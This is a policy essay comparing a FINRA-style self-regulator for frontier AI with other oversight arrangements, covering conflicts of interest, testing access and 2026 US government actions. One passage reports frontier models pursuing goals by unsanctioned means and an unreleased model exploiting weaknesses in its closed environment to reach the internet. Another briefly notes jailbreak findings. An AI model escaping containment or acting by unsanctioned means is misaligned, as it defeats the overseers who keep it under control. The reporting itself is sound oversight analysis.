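Excluding everyone with ties to a developer has its own drawbacks. In April, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run its testing office. He started on a Monday, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday because of his work at Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The department said only that it had "decided to move in a different direction" (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026).

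This doesn't look like the work of an ordinary conflict-of-interest rule, which would have covered OpenAI as well. Anthropic was then in a bitter dispute with the administration over its refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, so officials may have feared that Burns would favour the wrong company more than that he would favour the industry. Few people care which of thousands of brokerages a FINRA examiner used to work for, but everybody will care when there are only five developers. Remote ties can also raise suspicion. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports a complaint about White House staff with links to a nonprofit that an Anthropic investor had funded.

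A narrower rule could bar testers from examining their former employer's models. If a self-regulator's 100 testers came equally from five developers, 80 could still test each developer's models. But those 80 would be judging a competitor of their former employer, perhaps while holding shares in that employer. The self-regulator would have to make them sell the shares, and it could put people from several developers on every team so that no single company's alumni controlled a result.

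### Permission to test

FINRA can demand a brokerage's records and punish a refusal. Nobody outside the government has comparable power over an AI developer, so testers depend on the developer's permission, which it can withdraw. For example, an evaluator might test three of a developer's models and then find that the fourth does badly. If the evaluator publishes a harsh report, the developer can give the fifth model to someone else, or offer three days of access instead of three weeks. The evaluator would then lose the work and much of its knowledge of the developer's systems. It faces this pressure even if it takes no money from the developer, so paying testers from a neutral fund wouldn't be enough.

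Nguyen and colleagues write that without guaranteed access, an independent body can evaluate only what it is allowed to see. A developer may have good reasons for refusing access. Mitchell notes that in April Anthropic allowed only about 40 organizations to use its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities. But a developer with something to hide could give the same reason, and an evaluator outside the chosen group could not tell the difference.

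A legal right of access would let a tester write a harsh report and still test the next model. To be of much use, the right would have to cover more than the finished product. Testers may need the version without its safeguards, and enough time with it to find out what a thief or a clever user could get from it. Thomas would also require models used only inside the company to pass safety tests, and he would have staff audit the choice of training data, the training itself and the monitoring after release. Even then, testers would need the developer's engineers to answer questions and fix technical problems, and an annoyed developer could answer slowly. The self-regulator would therefore need the power to exclude days lost to such delays from the testing period.

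The right would also create a danger that FINRA has never faced. A body with early access to every developer's models would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies, according to Nguyen and colleagues, and some of its findings would be national security secrets. Developers could reasonably insist on strict security, but secret findings make a lenient regulator harder to expose. Critics of FINRA, by contrast, could at least look up brokers' records and count the restricted firms.

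### Harm without complaints

Customers of a dishonest broker notice that their money is gone, complain, and sometimes win settlements. FINRA's rule on restricted firms works by counting such events. The counts are imperfect, but researchers used them to find that the industry was rehiring brokers with bad records.

An AI self-regulator would be trying to prevent a different kind of harm. Thomas would limit it to catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and AI systems acting on their own. A model that could help someone start an epidemic might harm nobody for years and then harm millions. Suppose a strict regulator would keep the chance of a catastrophe to 1% a year and a lenient one would let it rise to 2%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90% under the strict regulator and 82% under the lenient one, so a decade without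 one would be weak evidence that the regulator was strict.

The victims would mostly be outsiders, too. An investor who distrusts a brokerage can move to another, but people can't protect themselves from an epidemic by refusing to use the model that helped cause it. The threat of lawsuits wouldn't deter developers much either. If a company worth $500 billion does $5 trillion of damage, it can pay for at most a tenth of it, and Thomas expects developers to discount the rest. Insurance is unlikely to cover the difference. He notes that the entire private nuclear insurance pool offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner.

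Near misses could partly replace complaints. Kevin Frazier, in the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, cites British government tests in which frontier models pursued long-term goals by unsanctioned means. Kahn reports that an unreleased OpenAI model, told to post a result on GitHub, spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in the closed environment meant to keep it off the wider internet. OpenAI paused the model's deployment and built new safeguards. The public knows about this because OpenAI chose to publish it. A self-regulator could require its members to report such incidents. Outsiders could then use the number and seriousness of the reports to judge the regulator, although a company that looked harder for problems would seem worse than one that didn't look.

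These differences make a conflict of interest more dangerous in AI than in stockbroking, because the possible harm is greater and leniency is harder to notice. They don't make the conflict stronger, and might even weaken it if developers believed that a disaster at one company would ruin them all.

### Nuclear plants and chemical companies

The American nuclear power and chemical industries each tried to regulate themselves after a disaster damaged the whole industry's reputation. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and in 1989 the American chemical industry's trade association started the Responsible Care programme.

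King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care worked. The programme recommended more than 100 practices, but each company set its own targets and reported on its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that fell short but had never done so.

The government had required factories to report their toxic emissions since 1987, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members. They collected ten years of reports from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for a plant of its size and type.

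Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to belong to the programme, and its members cleaned up more slowly than other companies. The whole industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half, and the cuts sped up after 1990, but only among companies outside the programme. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. They therefore do not conclude that membership made companies worse, but they found no sign that it helped. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

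INPO has a much better reputation. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose work King and Lenox discuss, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. His conclusion is a judgment about rare events, not a measurement like King and Lenox's. The contrast is still useful because both industries had a shared reputation to protect. But there were fewer nuclear plant operators, and regulation limited competition between them. They also had what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. INPO twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

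AI developers are similar in number to the nuclear operators. What happens to one developer can also affect another. After the Commerce Department made Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model in June, the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI, according to Thomas. Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, found that these codes appear only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe. AI may be becoming one of these industries, since Thomas cites a finding that 80% of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows.

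AI developers compete far harder than nuclear operators did. A utility couldn't take over a neighbour's customers after an accident, whereas a developer might gain millions of users from a rival's scandal, unless the government restricted the whole industry. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, lists free riding among the main threats to self-regulation, because the whole industry bears much of the cost when one company fails, so each company has less reason to spend its own money on prevention.

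Companies that share a reputation can also protect it by changing public opinion instead of their own conduct. King and Lenox suspect that this explains part of Responsible Care's failure. They conclude that self-regulation probably needs penalties from "informed outsiders", people independent of the industry who can find out how each company is performing.

A compulsory AI self-regulator with a capable supervisor would be close to INPO's arrangement. The voluntary plans look more like Responsible Care. In Google's first phase, auditors would hold developers to frameworks the developers had written, much as chemical companies chose their own targets, and the planned Standards Authority would have no supervisor. If one of these schemes failed as Responsible Care did, researchers would struggle to detect the failure, because AI has no public register of risks comparable to the chemical industry's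 emissions reports.

### Strict rules as a weapon

Small companies and open-source developers often fear that the largest developers will write strict rules to keep them out. Thomas thinks this danger is smaller in AI than among small brokerages. Training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing, so the price of a few tests won't stop anyone who can afford to train one.

That is true while the threshold covers only the most expensive models. Suppose training a model at the threshold costs $200 million and that cost halves every year, while the required tests cost $20 million. At first the tests add 10% to the developer's costs. Three years later training costs $25 million, and the same tests add 80%. A threshold that made sense for five rich companies could then exclude a startup, and the incumbents would only have to delay updating it for this to happen.

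They would have something to gain from doing so. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that almost equalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Kahn. Under the design in Thomas's second article, American cloud companies couldn't offer a foreign model that was closed, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's are, unless the self-regulator had certified it, and its developer would have no vote on the rules. Thomas has sensible reasons for this. Foreign staff couldn't get security clearances for the most sensitive tests, and foreign companies already list on American stock exchanges under rules they didn't write. But the design would let a body that American developers help run decide whether to admit their competitors.

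Thomas would have the supervisor, rather than the self-regulator, write the rules for openly published models. The supervisor would also keep a register of such models that had passed publicly funded tests. Companies that used a registered model would have to declare that they hadn't weakened its safeguards. This arrangement would keep the members from voting directly on their open-source rivals, although they could still lobby the supervisor.

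A rule could also shut out competitors by requiring something they can't do. If developers had to be able to withdraw a dangerous model within a day, a company that runs its model on its own computers could easily comply, but one that has published its model could not, because thousands of people may have copies. The rule might be a reasonable response to a real danger or a way for the first company to get rid of the second, and its text would be the same in either case. The board would have to ask what evidence supported the rule and whether another safeguard would be enough, such as removing the most dangerous knowledge from the model before publication.

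Both fears could come true at once, as they did at the NASD in the 1990s. An AI self-regulator could set tests that its members passed easily and outsiders found expensive. The unfairness to outsiders would be easier to correct than the leniency toward members, because a startup that failed a test would have good reason to appeal, while no developer would appeal a test it had passed too easily. Thomas also expects would-be entrants and their investors to object to anticompetitive rules during public comment.

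Joseph Hoefer, the AI chief at a lobbying firm, argued for an AI self-regulator in the Washington Examiner. He would make any compulsory scheme expire after five years unless Congress renewed it. To win renewal, the self-regulator would have to show that it had improved security without becoming "a cartel for the largest labs". Legislators would have to listen to excluded companies when the scheme came up for renewal. They would also have to listen to the largest developers, and the FDA's experience suggests that those developers would use the deadline to bargain over how long the tests may take.

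## Whether another arrangement would be less conflicted

A critic who rejects the FINRA model has to offer something better, and there are four realistic candidates. They differ in who pays, who decides whether a model can be sold, who may test it, and who can overrule the decision.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who decides | Who can test the models | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal practice in 2026 | Taxpayers | The White House and several agencies | The agencies, if the developer agrees | A court, if the developer sues |
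| Regulator created by Congress | Taxpayers or an industry levy | The regulator | The regulator, by legal right | Courts |
| Licensed private auditors | Usually the audited developer | The auditor, or an agency relying on its report | The auditor | The licensing agency |
| Self-regulator with a narrow role | Developers | A public regulator | Both bodies | Courts |

### What the government did in 2026

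President Trump said in his executive order of 2 June that nothing in its voluntary scheme for early access authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Fable 5, which had been out for three days. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using the model. Everyone lost access, presumably because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign. The department lifted the controls on 1 July.

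On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI did not want such government reviews to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions* in Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner works for the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also calls it an involuntary licensing regime in practice. Both companies got their models back on the market by negotiating. An article in Just Security had argued that courts would quickly stop the administration from requiring permits without a statute, but Commerce already had its export-control powers, and OpenAI's consent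 needed no statute.

No developer pays for this system or has a vote in it, so it lacks the conflicts that critics see at FINRA. The National Security Agency decides which models are covered, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. But developers help design the tests and help choose the "trusted partners" who see a model before the public does, according to the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *The Fight Over AI Is Really a Fight Over Who Governs*. The order provides for no hearing or public comment and creates no enforceable rights.

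The administration finished the detailed framework in early August but has kept it secret. Officials briefed a handful of companies on it and told them it would stay unpublished, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Companies that weren't briefed may not volunteer, because they don't know what they would be agreeing to. Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains that the advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued for information about the framework. FINRA, by contrast, publishes its rules, so a small brokerage can at least read them.

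The officials have secondary interests too. In Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source says the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress, Conner imagines a president who gives his own party early access to a model before an election, or holds back a model when his family has invested in a competitor. The administration also has an actual quarrel with Anthropic. The Defense Department had been trying since February to have the company designated a "supply chain risk". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raises the suspicion that the Fable shutdown was another attempt to hurt Anthropic.

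Conner concedes that the shutdown may have been legitimate. Outsiders can't tell, because the officials could have acted because they feared hackers, disliked the company, or both. By the National Academies committee's criteria, this is a severe conflict of interest, since the officials have wide discretion and nobody independent routinely reviews what they do. A developer could sue, but its model might be off the market for months, and it would be suing the people who will review its next model.

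The best argument for the system is its speed, since the government stopped a model within three days of its release. The government can also use classified information about threats that a private tester might never see. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argues that the June order provides the framework for a workable regime but should have made it mandatory. Conner proposes that Congress give the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override.

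Any of the other arrangements would also need some such limit. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* warns that an administration with unrestricted export-control powers would bypass a new AI law. It could bypass an AI self-regulator in the same way. Even if the self-regulator's board were independent of both the president and the developers, Commerce could still withdraw a model that the board had approved.

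### A regulator created by Congress

A government regulator with its own statute would have to publish its rules, give reasons for its decisions and defend them in court. Congress could give it a legal right to test models before release. Developers would not sit on a board overseeing it, and the law could bar its staff from owning shares in developers.

Thomas accepts that such an agency could work in theory, but objects that Congress "does not write statutes allowing civil servants to earn $1 million" and doesn't exempt individual agencies from the usual rulemaking procedures. He is probably right about the million dollars, but Congress has allowed higher pay for some scarce skills. A 2016 law lets the FDA pay certain scientific staff up to the president's salary of $400,000. At that salary, 100 engineers would cost $40 million a year instead of $100 million. The government could also hire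 testers through the national laboratories. Private contractors run most of these laboratories under their own pay scales.

Some good engineers would accept the lower pay. Britain's tax-funded AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023, has offered salaries far below Thomas's benchmark and still recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its budget was about £66 million a year by 2025, many times the $10 million the American testing office gets.

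The institute also publishes findings that reflect poorly on developers. In May 2024 it reported that every model it had tested was highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it reported weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it had tested, although the newer ones took its experts longer to break.

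The institute is a less convincing example of a regulator. Its 2024 findings did not name the models. It depends on developers for access, and it belongs to a government department that wants AI companies to invest in Britain and has signed partnership agreements with some of them. Most importantly, it can't block a release. A developer can put up with a harsh report if it can sell the model anyway, but it would fight much harder if the report could delay the release and cost it two months of revenue.

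Giving one agency every job also has a drawback. In a discussion of how the government designates frontier models, the Federation of American Scientists warns that if one body both sets the standard and verifies compliance, nobody outside it has the expertise to correct its errors. The body might subject a harmless model to expensive tests or miss a dangerous one. Even an agency with no ties to industry could make either mistake. Congress could reduce the risk by letting outside researchers repeat some of the tests.

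The president would also control the agency's leadership, as the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* now allows. The president would have the same control over Thomas's supervisor, so the SRO's only advantage on this point is its protected board. Choosing an agency over an SRO would remove one source of industry influence but also one obstacle to political influence. Which matters more depends on whether the developers or the president are more likely to want a dangerous model released, and they may often want the same thing.

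William Gruver, a retired Goldman Sachs partner, makes a different objection in *FDR's lesson for AI regulation* (2026). He says the leading AI companies favour direct government regulation, probably because it would protect them from newcomers. Amodei did ask for a federal agency, but Google and Hassabis asked for a FINRA-style body, so the companies' preferences don't show which design would protect them. The largest developers would elect governors of a FINRA-style body and lend it engineers to write the tests, so it seems at least as easy to turn against a startup as a federal agency.

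### Private auditors with a government licence

The government could instead license private firms to test models, and require developers to get one firm's approval before releasing a model. The firms could pay market salaries, and competition might produce better tests. The agency would need only enough staff to check the firms' work.

Aviation shows why governments find it attractive to delegate oversight to industry. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft manufacturers certify on its behalf that parts of a design meet its safety rules. In 2019 its acting head told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all of this work itself.

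Boeing's employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without the pilot's input. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor activated MCAS on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly in a 2012 simulator session, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the session, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived potential undue pressure.

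The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers at Boeing's urging. The FAA, a public agency with full authority to say no, had therefore come to defer to the company, as the Office of Thrift Supervision had deferred to Washington Mutual.

Boeing's representatives were more like engineers on loan to the FAA than outside auditors, because the company they were checking paid their salaries and decided their promotions. In December 2020 Congress addressed that problem by requiring the FAA to approve each representative and by setting penalties for managers who interfered with them. An outside firm with many clients would have more freedom from the start, because it could afford to lose any one of them.

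AI auditors would have few clients. If three licensed firms shared five developers, each firm would have 1.67 clients on average, and losing one would cost it about 60% of its auditing income. The government would also hesitate to revoke a licence, because that would leave two firms to do the work of three.

The Gujarat trial suggests that a licence isn't enough by itself, since the regulator there could already strike off dishonest auditors. The best version of this arrangement may be licensed AI auditors working under the trial's reforms, which were random assignment, pay from a central pool and repeat tests. Under the companies' December pledges, however, each developer hires its own auditor, and if the Standards Authority later certifies auditors, the companies being audited will also help decide who qualifies.

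### A self-regulator under a public regulator

Graham Steele, a former assistant secretary of the Treasury, argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us* (2026), an article for the progressive Roosevelt Institute, that an SRO could be part of AI regulation but never all of it. He worries about locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler likewise wants public oversight to make the labs take decisions in the public interest.

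Joseph Hoefer, the lobbyist who argues in the Washington Examiner for an AI self-regulator, proposes a similar division of labour from the conservative side. His private body would do technical work, such as writing benchmarks and investigating failures, and would advise the government, but it "shouldn't have the final word" on releases.

Requiring a public official to approve each release and answer for it would reverse the order in which FINRA and the SEC act. A lenient decision could no longer stand just because nobody appealed it. The requirement would also suit the Fifth Circuit, which wants government control over enforcement. But if the official could not check the test results, the approval would be a formality and the self-regulator would still make the decision.

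The public regulator therefore needs its own testers, but fewer than the self-regulator has. Suppose the self-regulator has 100 testers and the regulator repeats a fifth of their work, on models it picks at random. The regulator would then need about 20 testers. At the FDA's pay ceiling of $400,000 each, they would cost $8 million a year. The American testing office's current $10 million budget would cover that but leave little for computing. Developers would pay for most of the testing, and a lenient tester would run a one-in-five risk of exposure on each model.

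The self-regulator could still influence what gets tested. In his Council on Foreign Relations article, Vinh Nguyen predicts that the six companies, left to themselves, would measure whether AI can develop itself, how capable it is in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and how well people can control it. National security officials might care more about a model that can work out classified information, and civil society groups about leaks of personal data. He would add a class of members that includes banks, health-care companies, government laboratories and public-interest groups. They would advise on the standards, and if the self-regulator rejected their advice, they could say so publicly or appeal to a government overseer.

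These advisers would have no vote, but they would make it harder to quietly leave out an awkward test. Banks and hospitals would be especially useful because they are large customers that suffer when a model fails and can afford their own experts. But they also want new models quickly and cheaply, so they wouldn't always favor caution.

In principle, this arrangement is less conflicted than the FINRA model, because the people who take the industry's money no longer make the final decision. But it needs two competent organizations, and the United States doesn't yet have even one. Frazier's warning about delay also applies, since every release would wait for a second decision.

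### The argument that the FINRA model is obtainable

Supporters of the FINRA model can grant most of this and reply that their plan is the most likely to happen. Thomas says Congress has repeatedly created SROs when it wanted fast, expert regulation. The alternative, he writes, is the "episodic, reactive government action" of June and July. He also compared self-regulation with the alternative when he first proposed an AI self-regulator. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* summarizes his argument that technology companies already influence policy through opaque lobbying, which an SRO would replace with a formal, public process.

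The word "replace" is too strong, because companies with board seats can still lobby. Brokerages have seats at FINRA and also lobby Congress and the SEC. But recorded votes and published drafts would let outsiders see some of what developers now ask for in private, which is an advantage over the secret framework.

Gruver's version of the argument relies on history. Franklin Roosevelt rejected calls to nationalize the banks, and in 1934 the government gave self-regulating organizations the leading role in policing the securities markets. Gruver credits this model with the success of American capital markets compared with Europe's, although the two differ in many other ways. He also says that no investor would use a broker outside FINRA. But the law requires brokers to join, so this isn't much evidence that investors trust FINRA.

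The political argument looked stronger in July, before the administration's draft order stalled. An AI self-regulator with compulsory membership needs an act of Congress, as a government regulator does. Congress has not passed an act for either, though Thomas may be right that it would pass one for a self-regulator more readily.

By December the government had obtained only voluntary commitments, and the companies were planning a body with no supervisor. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a Cato Institute article, Londono (2026) calls the companies' agreement with the White House "in many ways a positive step" toward self-regulation, but notes that it leaves questions unanswered. A voluntary arrangement without a supervisor is easier to obtain than the FINRA model because it omits the supervision and compulsory membership that make that model defensible.

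The task force under Jay Clayton could still propose something stronger. When Trump announced it, he said it would consult consumers, public-interest groups, religious organizations and infrastructure providers as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Nguyen expects the task force to assess whether a self-regulator needs backing from new executive action or legislation. By early December, the task force had agreed on deadlines with the six companies but had not publicly recommended any of these arrangements.

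Hoefer thinks a voluntary start is acceptable because the government can learn what works before Congress makes membership compulsory. He cites FINRA's history, in which Congress didn't generally require brokerages to join an SRO until 1983. The NASD had registered with the SEC in 1939, so the voluntary stage lasted 44 years. For roughly the last 20 of them, the SEC directly regulated brokerages that stayed out. Congress could offer AI developers the same choice by having a government tester evaluate any company that left the self-regulator. The current voluntary plans don't include a government alternative of this kind.
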